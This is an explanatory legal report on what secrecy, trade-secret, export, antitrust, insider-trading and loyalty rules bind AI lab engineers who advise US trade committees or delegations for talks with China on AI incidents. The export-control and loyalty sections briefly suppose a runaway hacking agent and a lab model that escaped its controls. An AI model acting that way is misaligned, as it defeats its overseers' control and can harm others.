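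Trade advisers work under more detailed rules. *Title 19—Customs Duties § 2155*, a federal statute on trade advice, requires agencies to define which information needs confidential handling and, as far as feasible, to let advisers consult the people a trade policy would affect. To try to meet both aims, the Commerce manual lets advisers discuss a subject with colleagues if they do not reveal trade-sensitive information. They should avoid specifics, broaden the question and phrase it hypothetically. They cannot pass on documents or their own notes containing such information, even to a colleague with a clearance from another program.

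If Beijing had asked for warning of serious AI incidents within 48 hours, the engineer could not ask the lab's lawyers whether that deadline would be acceptable, but could ask how long the lab would need to confirm different kinds of failure. Asking indirectly probably works less well in talks about a single warning channel than in talks about a trade agreement covering thousands of products, because the lawyers would know where the engineer had been the previous week and could guess why the question had come up.

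The manual contains a warning of prosecution for disclosing classified information, but not for disclosing trade-sensitive information. Members serve at the pleasure of the officials who appointed them, so those officials can remove a member who discloses trade-sensitive information. The duty to protect confidential information continues after membership ends.

### Another company's secrets

The government can sometimes avoid the problem by not showing an adviser a rival's secrets. The same trade statute lets companies give the government trade secrets and confidential business information for use in trade negotiations. Officials can then share this material with designated colleagues and certain members of Congress and their staff, but not with industry advisers. The U.S. Department of Commerce decides what qualifies using the Freedom of Information Act's test for business information. In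 2018, the test largely depended on whether disclosure would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The Supreme Court loosened it in 2019, so the government can probably withhold more material from advisers.

Officials can still give advisers combined figures that do not identify any company. This might work for an industry-wide count of AI incidents, but it would not disguise one unusual accident at a well-known lab. The statute also covers only information submitted in connection with trade negotiations. It is unclear whether it would protect an incident report that a lab gave to the Treasury for the US–China AI dialogue, even though Chinese officials have placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

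**The Trade Secrets Act.** If an adviser learns a rival's secret, the obvious statute to check is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It sets a penalty of up to a year in prison, a fine and removal from office. It protects much more than trade secrets in the usual sense, including a company's "style of work", profits and spending.

The statute is much narrower in whom it covers. It mainly applies to federal officers and employees, including special government employees, who are temporary officials expected to serve at most 130 days a year. It also applies to company staff working at an agency under one exchange program, which Congress added to the statute in 2002. It does not normally apply to representative members, who are advisers appointed to speak for an outside interest. *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 219 to Members of Federal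 Advisory Committees*, a Justice Department opinion available from the Knight Institute, notes that the government generally does not regard representative members as its employees.

The wording may also leave a gap for ordinary officials who have left government. For company staff on the exchange program, the act covers anyone who is "or was" on assignment, so their duty clearly continues after they leave. For ordinary officials, it refers to someone "being an officer or employee" when they disclose the information. An engineer who spent three months as a temporary official, returned to the lab and only then described a competitor's safeguards could argue that the act no longer applied.

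The **Economic Espionage Act** of 1996 applies to anyone. Before it, no federal statute explicitly made stealing commercial trade secrets a crime, although prosecutors could sometimes use other laws. Anyone who steals or discloses a trade secret for another party's economic benefit, knowing or intending that this will harm the owner, now faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years if the person intends or knows that the offense will benefit a foreign government.

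An engineer who deliberately explained a competitor's unpublished security design to Chinese officials without permission could face the heavier charge. A careless remark would probably not qualify, because prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly.

Prosecutors must also show that the information was a secret and not part of an employee's general expertise. In a New York trial in November 2026, a trader accused of stealing a former employer's code denied using any secret recipe at his new venture, according to Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*. An AI researcher could easily make the same argument, because their most valuable knowledge may be a sense of which experiments are worth trying.

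The owner of a secret can also sue under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The owner doesn't have to prove a crime, only that the adviser disclosed or used the secret without consent and had reason to know that they were supposed to keep it confidential. A court can order the adviser to stop and award damages, which it can triple if the conduct was willful and malicious. The owner can also sue the adviser's company if it knowingly uses what the adviser brought back, so the company has a selfish reason not to ask about the meeting.

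Such cases can be difficult to win. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict for the manufacturer Comet Technologies and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove that others could have discovered Comet's secrets lawfully.

### Technical information told to foreign officials

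Telling a foreign official a secret can be an illegal export even when the secret belongs to the engineer's own lab and the lab is happy to share it. The Commerce Department's export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, whether by file transfer or in conversation. The location makes little difference, so an explanation given to a Chinese official at a Manhattan bank needs the same authorization as one given in Shenzhen.

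Most of what an engineer would say about AI safety probably requires no license. These rules don't cover published information, so the engineer can discuss any publicly available paper. The risk grows with detail, so explaining that a lab tests its models for hacking skills is harmless, but describing how to build a particular hacking tool may not be.

One exemption fits the proposed channel for AI incidents fairly well. The controls on technology for intrusion software do not apply to reporting a vulnerability, or to exchanging information with those responsible for fixing a cyber incident if the response requires it. An engineer could probably use this exemption to help Chinese officials stop a runaway hacking agent, but it would be a weak basis for teaching them more generally how the agent worked.

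The State Department runs separate licensing rules for military technology, and the Energy Department does the same for some nuclear assistance. The export rules also contain exceptions for certain government activities, but an engineer should not assume that an invitation to join the delegation qualifies for one. The delegation should identify the technical subjects beforehand and obtain any authorization in writing. A willful violation of the Commerce rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose civil penalties for accidental violations.

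The controls can also change quickly, as the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's newest models showed. A technical explanation that an engineer could lawfully give in May might need permission a month later.

### Rivals advising together

A delegation that wants advice on model testing may invite engineers from competing labs. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Exchanging plans about prices, customers or product launches can also be unlawful or serve as evidence of a secret agreement.

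According to the Commerce manual, serving on a committee does not exempt an adviser from competition law, nor does it create any special risk of liability. Exchanging information raises the same problems as it does in ordinary business.

Companies have broad protection when they petition the government, even if they do it together and their proposal would hurt competitors. Two labs could jointly urge the Treasury to negotiate a limit on how fast anyone trains larger models. But if their engineers informally agreed to delay their own next releases until the talks ended, advising the Treasury would not protect them. Asking American and Chinese labs to police themselves raises the same problem, because competitors would have to agree on some of the rules.

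A careful delegation would keep an official in the room, circulate an agenda and tell engineers to discuss release dates only with the government. Companies and individuals can face criminal charges for the most serious violations, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison. Injured customers or competitors can sue for triple damages.

### Trading on what the adviser learned

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public. The shares began trading on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Securities law already applied to private sales of the company's stock, but now anyone with a brokerage account can trade on news from a negotiation within minutes.

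Insider trading usually means trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal officials owe such a duty when they learn something through their jobs. A company adviser can take on this duty by promising confidentiality. A nondisclosure agreement could therefore make a stock trade illegal, even if the agreement would be hard to enforce against gossip. Passing the information to a friend who trades on it can also be an offense.

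A person can be liable for insider trading if they use confidential information about one company to buy shares in another. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned confidentially that his employer was about to be sold and bought a stake in a similar company, Incyte. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains that a jury found him liable because the news about Medivation was also important to Incyte's investors, and because the trade broke his duty to his employer. The judge fined him about $321,000. *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that the fine was three times his profits, the maximum the government sought, and that the judge also permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

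Panuwat told the federal appeals court in June 2026 that his employer's policies had permitted the trade. The case history in Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* listed no decision by the end of July. If the verdict stands, an engineer who learned of a new testing requirement could be liable for trading the securities of a rival lab, a chipmaker or a cloud company. Even if the verdict is overturned, a clear written ban on such trades would make the engineer's duty much easier to prove.

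An adviser who knows that the two presidents are about to announce an agreement on AI might also be tempted to bet on it in a prediction market. In 2026 the authorities brought an insider trading case against a Google employee that may clarify how far American commodities law covers foreign trading in these markets, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*.

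### Loyalty to the employer

Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, which requires them to protect its secrets and generally to tell it things that matter to their work. A lab could reasonably argue that an engineer who knows its main safety test is about to become obsolete should say so before the lab spends another six months on it. But the government may have told the engineer not to disclose this.

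According to the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that judges often consult, an employee need not pass on information if doing so would break a superior duty to someone else. Courts would almost certainly treat the duty to protect classified information as superior. It is less certain that they would do the same for an ordinary nondisclosure agreement that the engineer signed without telling the lab, especially if the lab was paying the engineer's salary throughout the talks.

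An adviser's duty to the lab can also limit what they tell the delegation. The delegation may ask an engineer why the lab's model escaped its controls when a truthful answer would reveal a trade secret. Federal law protects an engineer who discloses a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not give the engineer a general right to reveal the lab's methods just because they would be useful in a negotiation.

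The lab could settle most of this by signing a written release for its engineer before the preparation starts. It would agree that the engineer has no duty to report on the talks and that managers will not ask about them. It would promise not to punish the engineer for withholding information or for giving advice that hurts the business. It would also list the company secrets the engineer may disclose and to whom, and name a lawyer who can approve additions. The government should give the engineer a matching document listing what they may tell the lab, even if that is only the dates of the trip.

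The list should treat American and Chinese officials separately. American officials can promise to keep a secret and may face prosecution if they reveal it. Chinese officials owe the lab no duty of secrecy, and a secret told to them without an enforceable promise may lose its legal protection. A lab might therefore let its engineer explain a failed safeguard fully in the preparatory briefing but only outline it at the session.

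The lab cannot release the engineer from protecting secrets that belong to its customers or partners, and its release does not authorize an export or excuse insider trading. Even after the release, the engineer may still own the lab's stock and hope for a promotion.

The main duties are as follows. Prison terms are the maximum for one offense.

| Information | Duty | Who owes it | Main sanctions |
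|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Disclose only to authorized people, for life | Everyone who signs SF 312; the main espionage laws apply to others too | Loss of clearance and profits; ten years in prison, or life or death for some disclosures to foreign governments |
| Trade-sensitive and other confidential government information | Follow the committee's rules or the nondisclosure agreement | Committee members and people who sign | Removal; court order; claim for damages or profits |
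| Company information received through government work | Disclose only as the law allows | Federal officials, including temporary ones, and some company staff on assignment | One year in prison; fine; removal |
| Another company's trade secret | Do not take, use or disclose it without permission | Anyone, if they have the required knowledge or intent | Civil damages and court orders; ten years in prison, or 15 if it benefits a foreign government |
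| The employer's own secrets | Keep them unless the employer consents or a whistleblower law applies | The employee | Dismissal; lawsuit; prosecution in serious cases |
| Export-controlled technology | Obtain any required license before telling a foreign person | Anyone subject to US export rules | Civil penalties; 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| Competitors' business plans | Do not exchange them or make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition | Companies and their staff | Triple damages; ten years in prison for individuals |
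| Nonpublic information that could move share prices | Do not trade on it or pass it to traders in breach of a duty | Officials, advisers who promised confidentiality, and some people they tip off | Repayment of profits and a fine of up to three times their amount; 20 years in prison |

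## US trade committees and the case for advisers who represent their companies

An engineer who keeps every secret can still give advice that favors their lab. The US government openly accepts this in its trade committees. It appoints company staff to represent their companies and shows them confidential negotiating plans so that their advice will be useful.

### Why officials want advice from interested companies

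Trade officials often cannot tell how a proposed rule would affect a business. Suppose they are negotiating an agreement that lowers the tariff on a shirt only if its yarn comes from a member country. A shirt maker might know that no mill in those countries spins the yarn it needs, so the lower tariff would be useless to it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Voice of Business* argues that if rules for clothing are this complicated, rules for high-tech products must be worse. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants negotiators to have access to people who "actually know how to make stuff".

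A yarn mill owner on the same committee may want the rule because it would force shirt makers to buy local yarn. Neither adviser is neutral, but the officials know which company each works for and can judge their claims accordingly. An adviser treated as neutral may have interests that are harder to spot.

Officials also hope to gain political support. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that helps run the industry committees, credits them in *Industry Trade Advisory Center* with helping the United States present a "united front" abroad. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) says in *Advisory Committees* that the committees help it build support for its trade agenda. An industry that helped shape a position is presumably less likely to fight the result in Congress.

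This case is strongest when the advisers disagree. If every AI lab would rather test its own models than let a government do it, officials who consult ten labs will hear the same opinion from each. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) said that more than 80 percent of industry committee members came from corporations or their trade associations. The Chamber denies that business dominates the system and points to the makeup of the system's most senior committee. A later section covers whether advisers change the government's position.

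### The committees under section 135

Congress created the system in section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974. The president must seek outside advice on negotiating objectives before entering a trade agreement and, if feasible, before talks start. The president must also seek advice on how existing agreements are working and on other trade policy matters.

In return, officials must keep the committees informed about the objectives and positions of the United States and the other parties, according to OpenJurist's text of *19 USC 2155*. A company adviser can therefore learn what both Washington and a foreign government want. The trade representative does not have to follow a committee's advice but must tell it about any significant departure from that advice.

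The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026) describes three tiers of trade advisory committees. The Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations is the top tier. The president appoints its members, up to 45, and the law requires that they include representatives of labor, small business, environmental groups and consumers. The second tier consists of committees on broad subjects such as agriculture, labor and the environment, and the third consists of technical committees for particular farm products and industries. USTR says the system has 26 committees and about 700 advisers.

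Most company staff sit on the fifteen Industry Trade Advisory Committees, or ITACs, which Commerce and USTR run together. Each committee covers one field, such as steel, textiles or intellectual property, and can have up to 50 members. An AI lab would most naturally apply to the committee on the digital economy. The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* (2026) defines the committee's field as information and communications technologies, electronic commerce, and digital products and services.

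The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires the government's outside advisers to meet in public. Section 135 exempts meetings where open discussion would "seriously compromise" American trade policy or bargaining positions. A government employee called the designated federal officer must attend every meeting and can end it at any time.

The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *ITAC Operations Manual* (2018) contains the rules for these meetings. Once officials have approved a closed meeting, nobody can change its agenda. Within three days the federal officer writes a summary that the public can request. It lists the attendees and the subjects the committee advised on, but not the advice itself. The detailed minutes stay confidential. An outsider could therefore learn that a chipmaker's employee attended a meeting where the committee gave advice on China, but not what the employee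 recommended. Openness about whom each member represents mainly helps officials and the other members.

The public sometimes sees a committee's opinion at the end of a negotiation. Each affected industry committee must report to the president, Congress and USTR on whether the agreement is fair and reciprocal for its sector. Commerce and USTR take no part in writing these reports. But the duty applies to agreements made under trade promotion authority, a law that let presidents submit finished agreements to Congress under special rules. The latest version expired in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress has had no formal role in the current administration's tariff agreements, so the duty to report does not seem to cover those agreements.

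It is unclear whether section 135 covers the US–China AI dialogue. Chinese officials have placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, but a channel for reporting AI incidents is not obviously a trade matter. The digital committee's charter lets Commerce and USTR request other advice relevant to trade policy, so the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, could probably ask for the committee's views.

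Getting those views to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in New York, would be harder. The manual forbids the industry committees to send written advice to other agencies. A committee's chair can ask Commerce and USTR to forward a letter, but they can refuse. Section 135 lists the Treasury among the departments that can help organize a committee, so the president could create one on trade in AI and give Bessent's department a direct role.

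### How a company employee became a member

The manual describes how someone joined an industry committee before the rules changed in 2026. Suppose an AI lab wanted to put forward its head of security research.

The researcher had to be a US citizen and could not work full time for a government or be a registered agent of a foreign one. The lab, as the sponsor, would normally write a letter explaining why the researcher was qualified to represent its industry. Officials chose members mainly to represent their sponsors' interests and treated knowledge of the industry and of trade as "a secondary consideration". The lab might therefore have done better to nominate a lobbyist who could explain its position than the engineer who best understood its models.

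Officials then looked at who owned the lab. If foreigners controlled 50 percent plus one share, the lab did not count as American and could not sponsor anyone. If foreign ownership was 10 percent or more, the researcher had to show that it did not amount to control and would not interfere with advising the United States. A lab with a combined 12 percent held by foreign funds could therefore take part if it had a convincing explanation. Members also had to report immediately if foreigners later acquired 10 percent or more of their sponsor.

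This test is simpler than the one for a facility clearance, but it could still create paperwork for a publicly traded lab, because foreign investors could easily hold 10 percent between them without having any control. The rules for the 2026–2030 term use the same percentages but count only "known" foreign ownership.

Next, the researcher needed a Secret clearance from Commerce. A clearance from another agency did not count, even a Top Secret one from the Pentagon. The investigation could take several months, though Commerce could grant temporary access after a preliminary check. The manual did not require the lab to have a facility clearance. Members could read classified papers only on government premises, so the lab never had to store any.

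Before attending a meeting, the researcher would have had a security briefing and signed SF 312, a lifelong promise to protect classified information. Government lawyers also briefed new members on ethics. In 2023, Schnare told cleared committee members that they had to report activities such as foreign travel.

The researcher could then read papers in a Commerce Department room that was open from nine to four. USTR also posted confidential negotiating documents on a secure website. Members could not download or print them, and USTR could see which documents each member had opened.

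The researcher had to attend in person and could not send a colleague. This limited how many people at each company knew the plans, but the lab was not represented at any meeting the researcher missed. A company could normally have only one member on a committee and sit on no more than three committees.

Members could ask colleagues general or hypothetical questions as long as they did not reveal trade-sensitive information. They also had to keep the committee's advice secret. If officials rejected a recommendation, the researcher could not complain about it to a journalist or even describe it to the lab's chief executive.

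Members receive no pay and cover their own travel costs, as in 2018. The expense would be minor for a large lab with a Washington office. But for a ten-person startup in California, sending its chief engineer to several meetings a year would be a real cost, even if the startup had more to lose from the agreement under discussion.

### Conflicts of interest and competing companies

Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. If this law applied to the trade committees, the shirt maker's representative would have to leave the room whenever the yarn rule came up, even though the government appointed them to discuss such rules.

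Officials avoid this by appointing industry advisers as representative members, who are not government employees. Under the manual, they are therefore exempt from the conflict-of-interest laws and the standards of conduct for federal staff, but certain laws on "public officials" may still cover them.

The manual also tells members not to use their position for their own professional or financial benefit. This can be hard to apply, because an adviser who wins a helpful rule for the company may get a bonus for it. The adviser's job includes arguing for that rule in the committee, but not using what the committee learned to win a customer.

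In its *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations* (2026) for the most senior committee, USTR expected a very small number of members to serve as individual experts rather than as representatives. These experts would be special government employees, subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and might have to disclose their finances. A professor who advised the committee on AI in a personal capacity could face these rules, while a lab's representative on the same committee would not. The industry committees have no members of this kind.

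Rival companies on a committee remain bound by competition law. A fixed agenda and an official in the room make an illegal agreement less likely during the meeting, but they don't control private conversations afterwards. The manual also lets members attend other industry meetings as long as they keep the committee's business confidential.

**Competitors' secrets.** Officials can also withhold a company's secrets from other members of the same committee, or release them only as combined figures. A company should mark what it considers sensitive. If officials decide the material does not qualify for protection, they may share it with the committee, just as they may share advice that companies give in confidence.

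How a company passes on information therefore matters. Suppose a lab opposes a proposed deadline for reporting AI incidents because it could not repair a flaw in time. Officials can probably keep the flaw from competitors if the lab explains it in a confidential letter, but up to 49 other members may hear about it if the lab's representative explains it at a meeting.

A lab does not need a seat to send such a letter. Section 135 requires the government to give private organizations regular chances to submit information and recommendations informally, and in confidence if necessary. A seat mainly gives a lab information from the government. Large labs with seats could learn the US bargaining position, which would give them an advantage over a small competitor without one. Protecting each company's secrets would not reduce that advantage.

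### The end of the clearance requirement in 2026

The previous term of the industry committees ended in February 2026, according to *Industry Advisory Committees Commerce Invite Nominations*, a copy of the 2022 notice. In March, USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) set out the eligibility rules for the next term. Members have to qualify for "moderate risk public trust" and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering nonpublic information, including confidential trade information, but the rules do not mention a security clearance.

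Public trust is the government's term for positions, such as running a payment system, that do not involve classified information but in which a dishonest person could do serious harm. The government checks the person's background, but passing does not give them access to classified information. The International Trade Administration's *ITAC 11 Charter*, which covers the steel committee, repeats the new requirements and budgets $370.50 for each background investigation.

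Other rules changed too.

| | 2018 manual | 2026–2030 term |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Secret clearance from Commerce | Suitability for moderate-risk public trust |
| Secrecy agreement | SF 312 | Nondisclosure agreement for nonpublic information |
| Who can close a meeting | USTR | Commerce |
| Usual meetings | At least three or four a year, in person | About six a year, in person and online |
| Selection | Sponsor's interests, knowledge and balance | The same, plus ability to advance the "America First Trade Policy" |

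The row on who can close a meeting uses the steel committee's charter for the new term. The change fits the Congressional Research Service's observation that Commerce and other departments appear to be taking a larger part in trade initiatives.

The "America First" criterion comes from the March notice and is not among the core criteria in the steel committee's charter. Both documents say that members serve without regard to political affiliation. But if officials prefer companies that already support the president's policy, they will hear fewer of the objections that make advisers who represent their companies useful.

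Neither the notice nor the steel charter explains why officials dropped the clearance requirement. They may have wanted to appoint members faster, since the investigation could take months and members serve at most four years before they need reappointment. The 2018 manual justified the requirement because members would generally receive classified or highly trade-sensitive information, so officials may also have decided to share less classified material. The move to online meetings fits that explanation, because officials cannot discuss classified information on an ordinary video call, but convenience could also explain the move.

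A member who has passed only the new check should not normally receive classified papers. This is less clear for another USTR committee, which advises on trade and the environment. USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations* (2026) for that committee requires either a clearance or a background investigation with a nondisclosure agreement "to serve and have access to classified and trade sensitive documents". This may mean that members without a clearance can see some classified documents, or the wording may loosely combine two groups with different access.

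Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, lets agencies show some material that foreign governments supplied in confidence to people who need it but have no clearance. Agencies can do this only if they protect the material as well as the foreign government would. The exception suits drafts of a trade agreement, which the other country has usually seen already, but not intelligence about what that country would secretly accept. It is not public whether USTR or Commerce uses the exception for the industry committees.

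Members no longer sign SF 312, with its lifelong promise about classified information, and the reporting duties that Schnare described for cleared members presumably no longer apply to them. Their main duty of secrecy now comes from the new nondisclosure agreement, whose terms the March notice does not give.

The change makes it easier for an AI lab to get a seat but probably means its adviser would learn less. An engineer without a clearance could advise on which incidents a government should have to report, but would probably not see an intelligence assessment of whether Beijing would honor the agreement. The change does not help the labs' many foreign researchers, because members still have to be US citizens.

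The Commerce Department filed the new digital and steel charters on July 16, 2026, so the industry committees seem to have gone about five months without a current charter. During that time, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. At least some members have since been appointed. MarineLink's *Wing Group CEO Andrew Branagh Joins U.S. Department of Commerce Trade Advisory* (2026) reports that Branagh's four-year term on the small business committee began on the day of the filing.

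USTR's *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee* lists the environment committee's members and their organizations, which include Trident Seafoods, the Steel Manufacturers Association and animal welfare groups. It is unclear how many seats on the industry committees are filled, or whether any AI lab has one.

### Advisers on export controls

Commerce has a separate group of company advisers for its controls on dual-use exports, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Six technical advisory committees advise the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that writes and enforces these controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Policy and Export Advisory Committees Seek New Members*. FreightWaves' *Commerce seeks industry members for advisory committees* reports that the industry members come from companies whose products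 are controlled and can serve for up to four consecutive years. They advise on how the bureau runs the controls and on technical details.

An adviser's employer can gain a great deal from the advice. Suppose the bureau wants to require a license for any AI chip above a certain speed. An engineer from a chip company could warn officials that a buyer might get around the limit by linking many slower chips. But the same engineer would also have a reason to recommend a limit just above the speed of the company's best-selling chip.

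Government engineers can check some of this advice by testing the chips or asking a competitor. A company's claim about what it would do if a trade agreement changed is harder to check, because it depends on plans that only the company knows. On the other hand, a small change to a technical limit can decide whether a company may sell a particular product to China, so a single company may have far more at stake in that limit than in a broad trade agreement.

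In past recruitment rounds, Commerce required members of these committees to get a Secret clearance because they might need classified information to make their recommendations. A chip engineer on one of them could therefore have been vetted more thoroughly than a lab's representative on the digital trade committee is now.

The technical committees had no obvious role in preparing for the September 2026 talks with China, since Greer said those talks excluded export controls on AI chips.

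## Company experts on the delegation itself

An advisory committee can comment only on wording it has seen. Once talks begin, the other government proposes changes, and a few added words can alter what an agreement covers. Suppose the American delegation arrives with a draft under which each government reports any incident where an AI model "gains unauthorized access" to a computer network, and Chinese officials ask to add "or attempts to gain". A diplomat might accept this as a minor extension, but a lab engineer would know that models attempt this all the time in the lab's own security tests, and that the new wording could require many pointless reports.

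A company engineer seated behind the diplomat can pass a note warning of a problem before anyone agrees to a proposal. Giving that warning by phone from California works only if the session pauses and the delegation is allowed to repeat the proposal over that phone. The case for bringing company experts therefore depends on how fast the text changes. It is weak for a weekend of talks that ends in a press statement, and much stronger for a long negotiation over technical definitions.

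### What trade advisers can do at the table

Section 135 of the Trade Act, which created the trade committees, also covers negotiations. OpenJurist's copy of the statute seems to predate Congress's 2015 amendments. Under subsection (k) of that copy, officials must inform and consult committee members before and during negotiations, as far as practicable. Officials may also name members as advisers to a delegation. The head of the delegation decides how far these advisers can take part in international meetings, but they "may not speak or negotiate for the United States".

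In the talks about shirts and yarn, a foreign government might offer to exempt one kind of yarn from the rule. The shirt maker's representative could tell the American negotiator during a break whether the exemption was worth having. The negotiator would then have to make the counteroffer.

The ban leaves a gray area because it still allows an adviser to speak in some cases. The head of a delegation could probably let an engineer explain to foreign officials how a test of an AI model works. But if those officials asked how soon a lab could confirm an incident and the engineer said three days, they might take that as the American position on a reporting deadline. A careful head of delegation would ask the engineer privately and then answer the officials.

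The subsection mentions "other appropriate parties" alongside committee members, so officials might be able to bring an engineer whose lab has no committee seat. Nobody has a right to attend, and the subsection, like the rest of section 135, may not cover the US–China AI dialogue.

### The 1979 guidelines and the published lists

Company staff joined American delegations long before the Trade Act. GAO's *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978) calls this a long-established practice in talks on agricultural commodities, in which the United States had taken part since 1937. The auditors found that these advisers had been useful but that almost all came from industry organizations. Officials had only recently begun to accredit consumer representatives.

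GAO also found that the commodity advisers did not fully fit the government's description of representative members, who are exempt from the conflict-of-interest laws. It questioned whether the industry members at the coffee talks were really temporary officials.

The roles of advisory committee representative and delegation member are hard to combine. In the Justice Department opinion *Applicability of Emoluments Clause to "Representative" Members of Advisory Committees*, Shiffrin reasons that representative members owe their loyalty to outside interests. But under the State Department's 1975 policy, everyone accredited to a delegation represents the United States. A coffee importer's employee who moved from an advisory committee to a delegation would have had to switch from representing those outside interests to representing the United States.

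In March 1979 the State Department published guidelines on private-sector members of delegations. Article III(c) requires the department to publish lists of the delegations that included such members. The department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996) covers the meetings of 1995. The American delegation to one of these, held in Geneva in January 1995 under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates telephone and radio networks, had four officials and eleven private-sector advisers.

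Eight of the eleven advisers worked for companies. The others were two consultants and the executive director of a trade association. AT&T and MCI, which were competing for long-distance customers at the time, each had an adviser, as did the regional telephone companies Bell Atlantic and NYNEX. Two more came from Bellcore, a research company that the regional telephone companies jointly owned, so the advisers' opinions were not all independent.

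Experts from rival companies can check each other's advice to officials when their companies' interests differ. If AT&T's engineer had recommended a standard that suited only AT&T's equipment, MCI's engineer could have pointed this out. The two companies would have been less useful as a check on each other at a meeting on telephone charges in Atlanta two months later, because both paid foreign telephone companies to complete their customers' international calls and stood to gain from lower charges. One official attended that meeting with four telephone company employees, two of them from AT&T.

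The balance varied widely from one subject to another.

| Meeting, early 1995 | Officials | Private-sector advisers | Where the advisers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, telecommunications standards | 4 | 11 | AT&T, MCI, IBM, regional telephone companies and others |
| ITU, telephone charges | 1 | 4 | AT&T, MCI, Cable and Wireless |
| UN Economic Commission for Europe, pollution and energy | 1 | 3 | Caterpillar and two associations of car and engine makers |
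| International Maritime Organization, crew training | 7 | 5 | Shipping, training and inspection organizations, and two unions |
| International Civil Aviation Organization, communications | 9 | 1 | An airline association |

The list covers only delegations with outside members, so it cannot show how common such delegations were. But it shows that the government was willing to send just one environmental official to a pollution meeting alongside three people from the industries that made the engines. The crew-training delegation looks more balanced, because the unions had reason to challenge the shipping companies.

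The department also published the names late. The 1995 list came out in December 1996, almost two years after the Geneva meeting. The State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1994) came out in April of that year and covered delegations back to June 1992. Nobody could have used either list to object to a delegation before it traveled. Late publication has an advantage for a closed session, though, because the public would eventually learn which labs had sent someone without learning what the two governments had discussed.

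The lists do not record how officials chose the advisers or which papers they showed the advisers. The 1975 policy required every member to be indispensable, but the presence of eleven outside advisers on one delegation suggests that officials applied this rule leniently.

Rutowski (1980), in *International Forums of Communication*, describes how delegations prepared just after the guidelines appeared. The first meetings usually included only government employees. Bringing in outsiders raised problems with antitrust law, conflicts of interest, security and the law on advisory committees. At these first meetings, officials settled the overall strategy and assigned people to draft position papers. The delegation and its support staff then approved the papers by consensus at later meetings. A company member who joined at that stage could presumably still object to a draft, but officials had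 already chosen the main issues.

Rutowski adds that the heads of American communications delegations rarely knew the subject well enough to assert policies of their own. Such a head most needs an expert but is also least able to notice when the expert's advice favors the expert's employer.

### When a company employee may speak for the United States

Section 120 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-241* (1982) gives telecommunications delegations an option that trade delegations lack. It exempts private-sector members from four criminal conflict-of-interest laws, including the one on matters that affect an employer's finances, when the government designates them to speak for the United States or otherwise represent its interests on a particular matter. Without section 120, a satellite company's engineer might commit a crime by negotiating over satellite frequencies.

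The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chooses, must first certify that the designation serves the national interest and that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified to represent the United States on that matter. A company engineer designated this way must also file the same financial disclosure report as temporary officials. An engineer designated to speak on satellite frequencies would not have the same protection when speaking about telephone charges.

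The test of qualifications has an obvious weakness, because it compares the company's engineer only with government employees on the delegation. If the government's best satellite engineer stays in Washington, the State Department can truthfully certify that no government employee on the delegation knows as much as the company's engineer. The national-interest test gives the department a reason to look further, but the law does not specify how hard it must look.

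Section 120 contains no rule on what the engineer can tell the satellite company afterwards, so the usual secrecy laws and agreements apply.

The law still appears to be in force. CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the US Code, prints it as a note to section 203 of the criminal code and shows no amendments, though the copy is undated. The law refers to committees that the ITU replaced in the early 1990s, but the Secretary of State can extend it to other international telecommunications meetings.

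It is hard to tell how often the department has used this power. The 1995 list describes all eleven outside members of the Geneva delegation as advisers, but an adviser could still have held a certificate to speak on a single subject.

A lab engineer at the US–China talks probably could not use section 120. The two governments may be setting up a communication channel for AI incidents, but talks about that channel are not a telecommunications meeting in any ordinary sense. To speak for the United States, the engineer would probably have to become a temporary official and either comply with the conflict-of-interest laws or obtain a waiver.

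### Companies without a seat

When one company has a seat on a delegation, its competitors may suspect an unfair advantage even if nobody leaks anything. GAO's *Postal and Telecommunications Sector Representation in International Organizations* (1998) describes such a dispute. The US Postal Service led the American delegation to the congress of the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail, and supplied most of its members. An association of private delivery companies, including FedEx and United Parcel Service, complained that the Postal Service was using this role to its own advantage. The association asked the president to appoint one of its people to the 1994 delegation but did not get a seat.

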